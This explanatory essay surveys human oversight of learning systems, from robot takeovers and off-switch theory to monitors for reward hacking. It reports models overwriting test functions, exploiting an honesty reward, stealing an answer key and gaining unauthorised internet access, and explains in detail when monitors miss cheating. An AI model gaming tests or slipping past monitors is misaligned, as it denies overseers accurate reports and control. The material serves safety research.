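Dangers that appear late take even more human time to guard against. In all three test games, the catastrophes could occur from the first moments of play. But in Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can die by walking off a ledge, a learner of that time might have needed 100 million frames to reach all the rooms that contain ledges. Watching those frames at 0.8 seconds each would take a person about two and a half years.

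According to the formula, reducing N or ρ reduces the human labor required. A Blocker that learns from fewer examples reduces N, and explanations of *why* an action is dangerous might help with that, though each label would take more effort. To reduce ρ, developers could begin with a learner that explores aggressively, or one trained in simulation to look for catastrophes. More efficient learning algorithms can raise ρ, because they stop producing catastrophes sooner. ReQueST lowers ρ without real danger by showing people imagined catastrophes.

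A learner could also call the person only when it nears danger or enters an unfamiliar situation. This saves the person time during long safe stretches, but the mechanism that decides when to call must never miss a new kind of catastrophe.

### Penalising or discarding flagged answers

Saunders and colleagues had chatbots in mind as well as robots. In 2016, Microsoft's chatbot Tay reproduced thousands of offensive messages before the company took it offline. A person could have checked each reply and blocked the offensive ones. Training a modern language model produces far too many answers for people to check, so developers use automated *monitors*, which are classifiers or other language models that look for signs of reward hacking.

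Most of this training takes place in closed environments, where a bad answer hurts nobody. The developer can therefore let the model finish its answer and, if the monitor flags it, either subtract a penalty from the reward or discard the answer so that it has no influence on the model.

An open benchmark built around Qwen3-4B, a small language model, compares the two. The model solves programming problems and earns 3 points if its code passes the tests and 0.5 for using the right format. The environment contains a deliberate fault that lets the model's code replace the function that runs the tests. Before training, the model tried this on 0.09% of problems. It learned to do it within 80 to 100 training steps, and at the end of training it cheated on 79% of new problems. On another 14%, it replaced the tests even though its code was correct.

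The experimenters first used a perfect monitor, which compared each answer with the real tests. Penalties reduced cheating to about 0%, and discarding reduced it to 0.9%. Both methods produced models that programmed slightly better than models trained in an environment without the fault. The experimenters had not expected this and could not fully explain it.

The small difference between the two methods plausibly arose because the monitor flagged only answers that failed the real tests. Correct answers that also replaced the tests stayed in the training data and earned full reward, so the model replaced tests more and more often. Penalties actively discourage cheating, which seems to have limited test replacement too.

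Real monitors make mistakes, so the experimenters reversed some of the perfect monitor's verdicts to produce versions with 90% and 70% accuracy. They also tried two realistic monitors. One was a *probe*, a simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity. The other was Claude Haiku 4.5, a language model they used to check each answer for cheating.

- **The 90% monitor with penalties** left an average of 15% cheating, because one of three runs learned to cheat.
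- **The probe** was right about 80% of the time during training with penalties, but no run learned to cheat. When the experimenters discarded flagged answers, one run in three did.
- **The language-model judge** was right only about half the time, though it caught roughly 85% to 95% of the cheating. Penalties still gave some protection, whereas two of three runs learned to cheat when the experimenters discarded the flagged answers.

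Across all the monitors, cheating rose above 20% in four runs that used discarding and one that used penalties. A monitor's accuracy by itself did not significantly predict how much the model cheated. Most runs ended with either almost no cheating or a cheating rate of 40% to 60%.

Monitor accuracy mattered more for how well the models learned to program. Its correlation with final programming performance was 0.83 with discarding and 0.75 with penalties. When an inaccurate monitor flags an honest answer, discarding only loses that answer as training data, while a penalty discourages the answer without showing which part the penalty was for. At equal accuracy, models trained with discarding solved about 2.3 percentage points more problems.

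The judge's results suggest that a monitor can prevent cheating despite many false alarms, as long as it misses few cases. Saunders and colleagues also accepted more false alarms in order to miss fewer cases when they set the Blocker's threshold low. The additional false alarms worsen performance on the task.

Both methods can fail through simple arithmetic. In the run that failed despite a 90% monitor, the penalty for a flagged answer was 3 points, equal to the reward for passing the tests. A cheating answer that the monitor caught kept its 0.5 points for format, and one that it missed earned 3.5. The average was therefore

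0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 3.5 = 0.8

which is more than the 0.5 points for an honest wrong answer. The model got most problems wrong when it was honest, so cheating still paid. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average to −0.1. In general, the penalty has to exceed the reward for passing divided by the share of cheating that the monitor catches, here 3 / 0.9, or about 3.3 points. A larger penalty also does more damage whenever the monitor flags an honest answer.

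Discarding answers fails when the monitor removes too many. If it removes more than half, each remaining answer has a larger effect on the model. Correct answers are rare, so a few cheating answers that the monitor misses may have the highest rewards of those left.

The benchmark is limited to one small model with its written reasoning switched off, and to three runs per setting. The experimenters also knew which trick to look for when they built the monitors, whereas developers in ordinary training usually learn about a fault in the reward because a model has started to exploit it.

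### How people review what the monitors flag

Training against a monitor can weaken it as an independent check. In its April 2026 alignment risk update on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic says it does not train directly against its monitors at this stage of training. When the monitors reveal reward hacking, staff look for the cause, such as an incorrect reward or a weakness in the environment, and fix it. This resembles reward repair more than blocking, because the person's judgement changes the objective.

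Anthropic tested a main component of this monitoring on a set of realistic reward hacks. The component flagged about 90% of them often enough that staff would have treated them as a severe problem in training. It did not reliably detect some hacks in which the model completed only the part of a task that would count towards its score, and it missed one in which the model stated a wrong answer so confidently that the automated grader accepted it. These hacks are hard for both people and the monitor to detect because the work looks like an honest attempt.

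To check the monitors and other automated graders, researchers spent tens of hours reading transcripts. They picked a substantial minority at random or by text search, without relying on any model's scores, because reading only flagged transcripts would not reveal what a monitor misses. They did not find many important misses. But tens of hours of reading covers only a tiny part of a large training run, so this is better evidence about common failures than rare ones. Anthropic acknowledges that its training monitors may not reliably catch rare incidents.

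Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes how the company reviews its training *environments*, each of which combines tasks with a way of scoring them. Automated monitors flag suspicious environments, and a person decides what to do about each one. These decisions became a bottleneck, and by spring 2026 Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could vet them. In April it stopped all changes to its environments for about a month. Staff used that time to flag more than 10% of the environments in use, for faults that included reward hacking and broken tasks, and returned them to use only after fixing them.

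Some reviewers also dismissed correct warnings as false alarms, which left faulty environments in training for longer than necessary. In response, Anthropic has tightened the criteria for dismissing a warning. The Road Runner Blocker had similarly failed because people mislabeled some of its training data.

Sometimes staff noticed a problem only after the model had learned from it. In February 2026, Mythos Preview began to leave notes for "the reviewer" in its code, even on tasks where nobody had mentioned one. It also kept adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward meant to encourage honesty. Anthropic restored a copy of the model saved before this behaviour began, discarding three days of training, and changed the environments. Restoring a saved copy works for a language model in a closed environment, where discovering a problem late mostly wastes computing, but it cannot undo an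 injury caused by a robot.

Anthropic also studied what might happen with much weaker checks. In *Training a Misaligned Reward Seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a large model on 80 real environments that they knew were hackable. In simulated security tests, the trained model attacked outside computer systems to steal an answer key, which it had never done before the training. It appeared well behaved in tests that had no clear grader, so the problem was hard to detect with ordinary behavioural tests. Because all 80 environments were faulty, the experiment shows what large-scale reward hacking can do to a model, but not how much harm comes from the few faulty environments that escape review.

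Some failures do require blocking. In July 2026, Anthropic reported three incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security evaluations, after being mistakenly left connected to the internet in an outside partner's test environment. It has since added a classifier that monitors for attempts to escape a test environment and for unexpected internet access. The classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later put a similar classifier into its higher-risk training environments. Both classifiers block actions as the Blocker did, but they also stop the task, whereas the Blocker substituted a safe action and let the learner continue.

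People can do only a small share of this work, as the search for similar incidents shows. Anthropic scanned about 481 million transcripts from evaluations, training environments and other sources for signs of internet access, and its model Claude then reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan picked out. At one minute per transcript, reading those would have taken one person about 77 years of full-time work. The search found the four incidents already known by then and no others as severe.

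Automated monitors may also become less reliable as models improve. Many of them read a model's answers and written reasoning. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, worries that these will catch fewer problems as models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. This makes it more urgent to develop monitors that read a model's internal activity, of which the probe in the Qwen benchmark was a simple example. Anthropic already uses some that translate this activity into text, but Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

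## Taking over from robots while they learn

An operator who takes over a robot's controls, rather than only blocking an action, usually spends several seconds steering the robot back towards its goal. The recording contains a series of actions that the operator thought better than the robot's, and it marks when the operator found the robot's behaviour unacceptable. Learning algorithms differ in which of these they use.

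The actions an operator demonstrates can matter a good deal. In *OHP-RL*, Mo, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a robot arm to pick up and move a bag of sand. Their method pulls the policy towards the operator's action and away from the action it replaced. In some runs the operator guided the arm back towards the task, and in others only moved it out of the unsafe region, with much the same effect as blocking an action. The success rate was 68% with guidance and 52% without, compared with 66% and 30% for a rival method that imitates the operator more closely.

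### Imitating the operator

*Behavioural cloning* trains a policy to copy recorded demonstrations. A small mistake can take the robot into a situation that no demonstration covers, where it is likely to make another. Suppose the policy errs with probability ε per step in familiar situations and, in the worst case, never recovers from an error. Over a task of T steps it makes about εT first errors (if εT is small), and each spoils half the task on average. The expected number of wrong steps is therefore about

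εT × T/2 = εT²/2

which grows with the square of the task's length. DAgger ("dataset aggregation"), published in 2011, makes this growth linear. It lets the learned policy act, asks an expert what they would have done in each state the policy reached, adds the answers to the training data and trains again. The policy now learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. If its error rate there is also ε, the expected number of wrong steps is only εT. With ε = 0.001, a 100-step task gives about 5 wrong steps under cloning and 0.1 under DAgger. Doubling the length gives about 20 and 0.2.

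Luo, Dong and colleagues point out in *RLIF* (2023) that labelling states afterwards is unnatural in driving or robotics, where people react to events as they happen. HG-DAgger ("human-gated") instead lets the person watch, take over when they see fit and hand control back. The policy imitates what the person did while in control.

A robot that learns by imitating its operator needs no reward, so it cannot exploit a faulty one. But imitation assumes that the operator acts nearly perfectly, and it gives the robot no way to do better than the operator. If a safety driver slams on the brakes just before a collision, an imitator learns to slam on the brakes, when it should learn to avoid getting that close.

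### Takeovers as data for reinforcement learning

A robot can outperform its operator if a reward, and not the operator's example, decides which actions are good. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, built a system of this kind called HIL-SERL. It works as follows:

1. The operator drives the robot by hand to collect about 200 examples of a completed task and 1,000 of an uncompleted one. A classifier trained on them supplies the reward, which is positive on completion and otherwise zero.
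2. The operator records 20 to 30 demonstrations.
3. The robot practises, and the operator takes over with a 3D mouse when it gets stuck or heads for a state it cannot recover from.
4. The program stores the operator's actions alongside both the demonstrations and the robot's own practice. Each training batch draws equally from the two stores, so the operator's actions carry more weight than their number alone would give them.

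The experimenters compared HIL-SERL with imitation policies trained on the same amount of human data. A selection of their tasks shows the range:

| Task | Training time | Success, imitation | Success, HIL-SERL | Seconds per attempt, imitation / HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insert a memory card | 1.5 h | 29% | 100% | 8.3 / 4.8 |
| Pick up and plug in a USB cable | 2.5 h | 26% | 100% | 13.4 / 6.7 |
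| Press a cable into a clip | 1.25 h | 95% | 100% | 7.2 / 4.2 |
| Fit a car dashboard with two arms | 2 h | 41% | 100% | 20.3 / 8.8 |
| Fit a timing belt with two arms | 6 h | 2% | 100% | 9.1 / 7.2 |
| Flip an object in a pan | 1 h | 46% | 100% | 3.9 / 3.8 |

HIL-SERL also reached 100% success on the remaining tasks. One of these was whipping a block out of a Jenga tower. Live corrections were impractical there, and the robot learned from 30 demonstrations and its own practice, so takeovers can't explain that result.

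Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long takeovers that end in success, because these make the robot overestimate the value of its situation. This is probably because the algorithm estimates a state's value partly from what happened next, so a state in which the robot was stuck gets a high value if the operator then finished the job.

### When the robot can finish the task the wrong way

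HIL-SERL depends on its success classifier being right. *Res-HIL* (Iavorskaia, Dietz and colleagues, 2026) tested it on a task in which an arm fits a lid into an opening, one edge first and then the other. Pushing the lid straight through could damage the parts. After 45 minutes of training, HIL-SERL succeeded in 84% of tests. In the other 16%, the robot pushed the lid through without following the prescribed sequence, which its designers had ruled out.

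A reward based only on whether the lid is in place is the same for forced and correct insertions, so discounting favours the quicker method. Suppose forcing the lid takes two seconds and the correct sequence takes three. At the seven steps per second and discount factor of 0.97 used in these experiments, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.97¹⁴ ≈ 0.65 at the start of a forced insertion and 0.97²¹ ≈ 0.53 at the start of a correct one. Takeovers add examples of correct insertion, but HIL-SERL does not record that the operator objected. Each forced insertion that the operator fails to stop then teaches the robot that forcing yields more discounted reward.

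Mo and colleagues describe a similar case in which a robot has to press a bell from above. A policy trained without using takeovers as preferences tended to rush in sideways, which risks tipping the bell over, but the reward depends only on whether the robot completed the press.

### The takeover as the reward

A year before HIL-SERL, Luo and colleagues proposed RLIF ("reinforcement learning from intervention feedback"), which uses the operator's decision to take over as the training signal. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before a takeover and 0 to every other step, with no task reward. Because reinforcement learning counts future rewards as well as immediate ones, the robot learns to avoid situations that lead to takeovers. In the driving example, that means keeping a safe distance.

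In the lid example, if an operator steps in whenever the robot begins to force the lid, the robot receives a penalty of 1 for forcing it and none for inserting it correctly. Nobody has to define success by hand or train a model to recognize it. Imitation shares that advantage, but of the three approaches, only RLIF can both learn without a correct task reward and outperform the operator.

The theory behind RLIF separates the operator's judgement from their skill. It assumes that the probability of a takeover is

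β if Q_ref(s, a_operator) > Q_ref(s, a_robot) + δ, and 1 − β otherwise.

Q_ref is the return that the operator expects from an action, δ is how large a mistake they tolerate, and β is close to 1, such as 0.95. Let a policy's *shortfall* be the true return it loses compared with the best policy. Luo and colleagues prove that

shortfall of RLIF ≤ min(shortfall of judgement, shortfall of skill) + δε/(1 − γ)

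"Judgement" means the policy the operator has in mind when evaluating the robot, and "skill" means the policy they carry out with the controls. ε measures how often the learned policy departs from these two. DAgger's bound contains only the shortfall in skill, so a clumsy operator with good judgement can do more with RLIF than with DAgger.

Experiments with simulated operators supported this. On a two-legged walking task where a reference expert scores 100, an operator policy that scored only about 20 was enough for RLIF to train a policy that scored 103, while HG-DAgger's policy scored 12. When takeovers came at random times, RLIF scored 19, so the timing carried most of the information. The simulated operators decided when to take over using a value function learned separately from their actions, so their judgement was far better than their skill. With a real person, RLIF learned to fit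 a peg into a hole with a 1.5 mm tolerance in 20 minutes, succeeding every time, and to unfold a cloth with 95% success.

RLIF replaces one proxy for what people want with another, the time the robot spends without a takeover. Maximising that time matches what people want only if they notice what matters. If the operator misses a forced lid, the robot scores 0, the same as for a correct insertion. It also scores 0 for standing still until the operator loses patience. On the blocked on-ramp, RLIF would penalise the waiting if a passenger took the wheel, but not if the only supervisor was watching the average speed.

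Takeovers alone may also give the robot too little information about what it should achieve. When Mo and colleagues removed the task reward from their own method, success at pressing the bell fell from 100% to 34%. HACO, an earlier method that learns from takeovers without a task reward, had success rates between 0% and 6% on their three tasks. Neither method is RLIF, but both results suggest that RLIF performs worse for lack of a task reward.

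Res-HIL learns small corrections to a frozen imitation policy. It both trains them to match the operator's actions and penalises the three steps before a takeover, by 0.05, 0.03 and 0.018. On an easy peg task, it reached 100% success in 8 minutes with the penalty, and 92% after 30 minutes without it. But only the first two takeovers in an attempt are penalised, so the penalties total at most about 0.2, against a reward of 10 for success. They can speed up learning but are far too small to outweigh a reward that counts the wrong thing as success. Res-HIL did learn to insert every lid in the prescribed order, but this is more likely due to its demonstrations and imitation of the operator than to the penalties.

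### How people really intervene

RLIF's simulated operators respond to bad actions, and HG-DAgger relies on operators making good corrections. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) tested both assumptions. Eight participants with experience controlling robots remotely supervised a simulated arm on three tasks while it trained with HIL-SERL. The 24 runs produced about 200,000 transitions, about 40,000 of them under human control. To score the actions, the experimenters trained an expert policy for each task and used its estimates of how quickly an action would lead to success.

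People took over when the robot had stalled or slipped back, although its action at the moment of takeover was about as good as its actions at other times. A model based on progress over the previous nine steps predicted 61% of takeovers in new data, compared with 45% for a model like RLIF's. But only 17.5% of the takeovers predicted by the progress-based model took place, so much about the timing remains unexplained.

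This pattern suits the on-ramp, where the harmful behaviour looks like a stall. It is less reassuring for the lid, because a robot that forces the lid in appears to be progressing well.

The corrections were also worse than the algorithms assume. The operator's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections, depending on the participant. Actions during takeovers implied 3.16 times as many steps to the goal as the best available action, compared with 1.91 times for ordinary demonstrations. After 30% of takeovers, the robot was further from success. Some of this may come from the study's design. Participants watched two camera views on a screen and had simplified controls. An operator who prefers to grasp an object from the left may also score badly if the expert policy learned to grasp it from the right.

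Taking over is harder still when the robot is a humanoid. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from imperfect corrections, divides each takeover into an adaptation phase, when the operator adjusts to the robot's posture and often hesitates or pulls back the robot's hand, and a recovery phase. In its experiments, a policy trained with HG-DAgger picked up the hesitation and did worse than the policy it started from. *ROVE* places its penalty at the end of the adaptation phase, so that the learner treats the hesitation as part of the failure. Over three rounds of practice and correction, success rose from 45% to 80% at wiping a whiteboard and from 57% to 87% at putting bread in a toaster.

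An operator who could see a mistake coming would have less to recover from. In *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes*, Jiang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) gave the operator a headset that draws the robot's next 1.5 seconds of planned motion in the real workspace. Their method then trains the policy to prefer the operator's motion to the plan it replaced. With five correction episodes per condition, average success was 70.3%, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger. When they started from a large pretrained policy, the averages were 76.9% and 57.8%. Both the preview and the training method differed from HG-DAgger, so these figures don't isolate the benefit of the preview. In a separate comparison, early corrections led to about a tenth as many unnecessary recovery movements as late ones. The headset shows where the gripper will go, but the operator still has to work out what will happen to the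 objects.

### Why Q-OIL uses two critics

If corrections are only somewhat better than the robot's own actions, the robot should try them but not be bound by them. Q-OIL does this by adding a small bonus to the reward for every step the operator controls. The difficulty is keeping the bonus from rewarding whatever made the operator step in.

Algorithms of this kind use a *critic*, a network that estimates the return from taking an action a in a state s. It learns from the immediate reward r plus its own estimate for the next state s′ and next action a′. With a single critic, the target is

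Q(s, a) = r + bonus + γQ(s′, a′)

Suppose the robot fumbles a grasp and the operator takes over for the next 40 steps. With Q-OIL's usual bonus of 0.025 and γ = 0.99, the takeover earns about 0.83 in bonuses, close to the reward of 1 for completing the task. The estimate for the fumble includes nearly all of this because the takeover came next, so the robot would learn to fumble in order to get help.

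Q-OIL therefore trains two critics:

Q_task(s, a) = r + γQ_task(s′, a′)
Q_optimistic(s, a) = r + bonus + γQ_task(s′, a′)

The policy follows the optimistic critic, which adds the bonus for the current step but uses the task critic's estimate of future value, which contains no bonuses. This raises the value of the operator's actions without raising the value of the fumble that preceded them. In simulation, success stayed stable for bonuses between 0.01 and 0.5 with two critics, but fell as the bonus grew with one.

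Four participants then supervised six methods on two simulated tasks. Q-OIL did best, while HIL-SERL and RLIF failed to learn within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. Since that is a small number of steps, the result shows that they learn slowly from such corrections, not that they cannot learn. On a real two-armed robot, Q-OIL put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack in 50% of attempts. The strongest competing method never succeeded and needed the operator for 25% of training steps, compared with 18% for Q-OIL.

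The bonus loses influence as takeovers become rarer, so the robot returns to optimizing its task reward. Teegavarapu and colleagues count this as an advantage because clumsy corrections have no lasting effect, but it is one only if the task reward is right. If the task reward counts a forced lid as success, the robot drifts back towards forcing it once the operator takes over less often. Only a small permanent term that trains the robot to imitate past corrections counteracts this drift.

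### Automating the operator

Like the person who trains a Blocker, the operator has to watch the whole time, and takeovers add manual work. In tests on five real tasks, operators controlled the robot for 34.3% of HIL-SERL's training steps. *UniIntervene*, published in June 2026, hands most of this work to a program. A network estimates how close the robot is to success. It learns from recorded attempts, with a target that rises evenly from 0 to 1 in a successful attempt and stays at 0 in a failed one. The program adds up how far recent steps fell short of a normal rate of progress and multiplies the sum by the remaining distance to success. If the result is too high, the program takes over, searches its memory for a similar earlier failure, and steers the robot towards a good state reached later in that attempt.

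This cut the human share of control by 57%, to 14.6%. The reported 8.6% gain in success is relative. The rate rose from 81% to 88%, or seven more successes in 100 test attempts. The successor, *UniIntervene++*, compared the methods again in October 2026 on a partly different set of five tasks, with 60 test attempts per task.

| Method | Success, June | Human control, June | Success, October | Human control, October |
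|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 81% | 34.3% | 83.7% | 54.0% |
| UniIntervene | 88% | 14.6% | 83.7% | 18.8% |
| UniIntervene++ | – | – | 89.7% | 0.8% |

The saving in labour held up in the second comparison, but the gain in success disappeared.

UniIntervene sets its rules for stepping in before training starts, so they may no longer fit once the robot has improved. UniIntervene++ learns during training when to leave the robot alone, guide it towards a demonstrated path or run a scripted program for the task. It also forces stretches of unassisted practice to test what the robot can do by itself. In a ring-moving task, the robot's own policy controlled it 36% of the time early in training and 91% by the end.

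Although a human was in control only 0.8% of the time, some form of assistance was in charge for 56% of training steps across the five tasks. Success fell to zero on both tasks that the experimenters tried without the scripted program. Much of the human effort had moved from the person at the controls to whoever prepared that program.

Automating interventions also removes the human judgement that could expose a wrong reward. The Blocker at least copied a person's decisions about what was unacceptable, whereas UniIntervene's trigger learns from labels of success and failure. If those labels count a forced lid as a success, estimated progress rises smoothly while the robot forces the lid, and the program does not step in. Both systems keep a person available to take over, but someone who is needed for fewer than one step in a hundred may not be watching closely.

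### Longer tasks and less visible success

Most of these tasks take a few seconds, and camera images show whether the robot has finished. HIL-SERL's classifiers for detecting this were usually more than 95% accurate, and its average attempt took 5.4 seconds. To assemble a whole shelf, the experimenters trained separate policies for the panels and linked the policies with scripted movements.

Performance drops when either condition weakens. Iavorskaia and colleagues gave HIL-SERL 45 minutes to learn to route a cable around a post and then plug it in, and it never succeeded. Res-HIL, which started from an imitation policy that already succeeded about half the time, succeeded 88% of the time with the same two cameras. In the tests by Mo and colleagues, HIL-SERL succeeded 98% of the time at pressing the bell, but 36% at pushing a ball and 16% at moving the sandbag. They found tasks were harder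 to learn when success was ambiguous or varied in appearance.

These studies provide less evidence on misspecification than on success rates. The lid and bell examples come from experiments on learning speed, and none of the studies deliberately gave a robot a wrong reward to see whether takeovers would correct it. The real-robot results also come from few operators, in some cases one. Operators can only be expected to take over when something looks wrong, and in the glucose simulator, doses chosen to save money at the expense of the patient's health could look reasonable at every step.

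## Learners that ask for help or defer before acting

A person has to watch a robot to be able to take over from it, and as the robot improves, they spend more of that time with nothing to correct. Training a Blocker on an already careful Pong learner, for example, would have taken months of watching. A learner can instead call a person when it needs one. The person can do other work between calls, but the learner has to detect when it would go wrong.

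How well a system recognises the cases it may get wrong can matter more than how often it is right. *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 AI systems on audits of patient records, such as deciding whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Each system gave a verdict and a confidence level, and clinicians would review only some of the verdicts. Working alone, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Sonnet 5 72.5%. To reach 76% reliability, clinicians would have to review 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases but only 29.6% of Sonnet 5's.

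### Why small risks add up

Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, studied when a learner can ask rarely and still be safe. By a catastrophe they mean any irreparable harm, from a crashed vehicle to a serious medical error. In each round the learner observes a situation and either acts or queries a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff μ for a round is the probability of getting through it without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The learner's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is therefore a product:

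μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

where T is the number of rounds. Most learning theory adds payoffs up instead, and by that standard a learner that scores 0.999 in every round is nearly perfect. But 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times is about 0.37, so this learner has a 63% chance of causing a catastrophe within 1,000 rounds. At 0.9999 per round the chance falls to about 10%.

Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the learner's. Plaut and colleagues want both this regret and the share of rounds with a query to approach zero as the number of rounds, T, grows. Their regret requirement is much stricter than the usual one, which lets mistakes continue as long as the average loss per round shrinks.

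The learner never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see whether a catastrophe happened but not how likely it was. It learns only from the mentor's actions, so there is no written reward to misspecify, and the same guarantee covers every payoff function that meets the theory's assumptions. However, the guarantee is weaker if the mentor performs poorly.

### When asking rarely is not enough

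The first theorem shows that, in the worst case, a learner that queries its mentor at a rate approaching zero is almost certain to cause a catastrophe, even if the mentor never would.

The proof divides the situations into many small sections. In each section, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and learning which action is safe in one section doesn't help the learner in any other. Suppose a learner meets a million situations spread evenly over 10,000 sections and makes 1,000 queries. At least 9,000 sections contain no query, so the learner has to guess there, and it guesses wrong about 450,000 times. If a wrong guess carries an average risk of 1 in 40,000, the learner's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about e^(−11.25), or 1 in 77,000.

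Ten thousand well-placed queries would solve this example. But any learner that asks less and less often will fail for some number of sections larger than its number of queries and smaller than the number of rounds.

### When asking rarely is enough

The positive theorem rules out such environments with two assumptions. The first, *local generalisation*, is that the mentor's advice for one situation remains nearly as good in a similar one:

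|μ(x, mentor's action for x) − μ(x, mentor's action for x′)| ≤ L × distance(x, x′)

L measures how quickly advice loses its value as situations become less similar to the one it was given for. For example, a doctor's advice about a 3 mm spot on an X-ray should usually apply to a 3.1 mm spot too. Without some assumption that advice carries over to similar situations, a single wrong action could be fatal no matter how familiar the situation looked.

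The second assumption is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. One measure of simplicity is the *VC dimension*, the largest number of situations for which the class contains a policy for every possible way of assigning one of two actions to each situation. For example, the class of rules "brake if the car ahead is closer than some distance" has a VC dimension of 1. In any single situation, some rules brake and others don't, but no rule brakes for a distant car and not for a near one. In the negative proof, each section adds a free choice, so the dimension grows without limit. A finite VC dimension is enough if situations do not cluster too heavily in any small region. If an adversary can pick every situation exactly, the theorem requires a finite Littlestone dimension, which is a stricter measure.

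The algorithm combines a standard learning method with a test for unfamiliar situations:

1. The learner keeps a weight for each candidate policy and picks one at random, favouring those with high weights.
2. At random moments it queries the mentor and lowers the weights of the policies that would have acted differently.
3. Before carrying out the chosen policy's action, it looks for the most similar earlier situation in which it asked for help and the mentor took *that same action*. If even this situation is too different, the learner queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do.
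4. Otherwise it acts alone.

The weights limit how often the learner departs from what the mentor would have done, and the distance test limits how much each departure can cost. Together they give

added chance of catastrophe ≤ number of mistakes × L × distance threshold

With 100 mistakes, L = 0.1 and a threshold of 0.01, that is at most 10 percentage points. For longer runs, the algorithm uses a smaller threshold, which shrinks faster than the mistakes accumulate, so the total approaches zero.

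In the blocked on-ramp example, this learner might propose braking when the ramp is clear. If the mentor has only ever braked for an obstacle, the nearest example of braking is far from the current state, so the learner asks. It asks even if braking would greatly raise the mean speed, because the test depends on the mentor's past actions and not on a reward.

### What the guarantee costs

*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extended the theory to learners that must also earn a high reward, a problem the earlier paper had left open. The problem has no solution without help, because if one unknown action leads to high reward forever and another to low reward forever, a learner cannot tell them apart without trying one.

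Some earlier work avoided the difficulty by judging a learner only on how well it acts in the states it reaches. A learner that has caused irreversible ruin still scores perfectly by that measure, because nothing it does afterwards makes a difference. The 2025 paper instead compares the learner's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting point. If each step earns at most 1 and δ is the learner's bound on total irreversible damage, the learner falls short of the mentor by at most (T + 1)δ over T steps. With 1,000 steps and δ = 0.02, the shortfall is at most about 20 points out of a possible 1,000.

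The number of queries grows roughly as

T^((2n + 1)/(2n + 2))

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constant factors, a learner with a million steps would query the mentor on about 3% of them if n = 1 and about 53% if n = 10. With ten dimensions, halving the query rate takes a run about four million times as long. A camera image has far more than ten dimensions, though what matters is the smallest description that preserves similarity in risk.

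Plaut and colleagues say that the algorithm is not ready for practical use. Its queries decline slowly, though they expect that starting with recorded data would greatly reduce the need for them. It also requires a perfect measure of how unfamiliar a situation is, which nobody has. An imperfect measure could miss the kind of unfamiliar scene in which the Blocker failed in Road Runner, and the learner would continue without asking.

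The mentor in this theory always answers. *Agnostic Online Learning with Reliable Abstention* (2026) includes a harder variant in which the learner may abstain from predicting but learns nothing when it does. It abstains when the weighted share of its experts in favour of abstaining exceeds a threshold ρ. Its bound on wrong predictions is 1/(1 − ρ) times that of a learner that always receives the correct label, and its bound on abstention errors is 1/ρ times as large. At ρ = 0.1 these factors are about 1.1 and 10. A robot that merely stops when it is unsure is in a similar position, because stopping doesn't tell it what it should have done.

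### Deferring because the objective is uncertain

Plaut's learner asks because its algorithm includes a rule for asking. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a robot that simply maximises what people want would defer without such a rule. The robot can take an action whose value to a person is U, but it knows only a probability distribution for U. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or announce the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

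Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Acting at once is worth

0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2

and stopping is worth 0. A person who always judges correctly allows the action only when it is good, so deferring is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. The robot defers because the person's decision carries information that it lacks.

If the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, the value of deferring becomes

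0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 20 = 6 − 14e

Deferring beats stopping only while e is below 6/14, or about 0.43. At e = 0.5 the person's decision is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth −1. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare an off switch pressed at random to a lightning strike. Waiting for a random press is never better than choosing the better of acting and stopping.

The room for human error shrinks as the robot becomes surer that the action is good:

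| Probability of harm, according to the robot | Value of acting | Value of deferring if the person never errs | Error rate below which deferring is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | −2 | 6 | 43% |
| 5% | 8.5 | 9.5 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2.0% |
| 0% | 10 | 10 | none |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a person who never errs is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. A robot that is certain of the action's value has no reason to defer to anyone who might make a mistake.

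People probably err less when more is at stake. The paper models this by assuming the person allows the action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, the person in the example would wrongly stop the good action 27% of the time but allow the bad one only 12% of the time, and deferring would be worth about 3.4.

Sometimes a robot should not defer. In the paper's example, a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not defer to the toddler, because the goal is clear and the toddler is a poor judge of driving.

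### When the robot is confidently wrong

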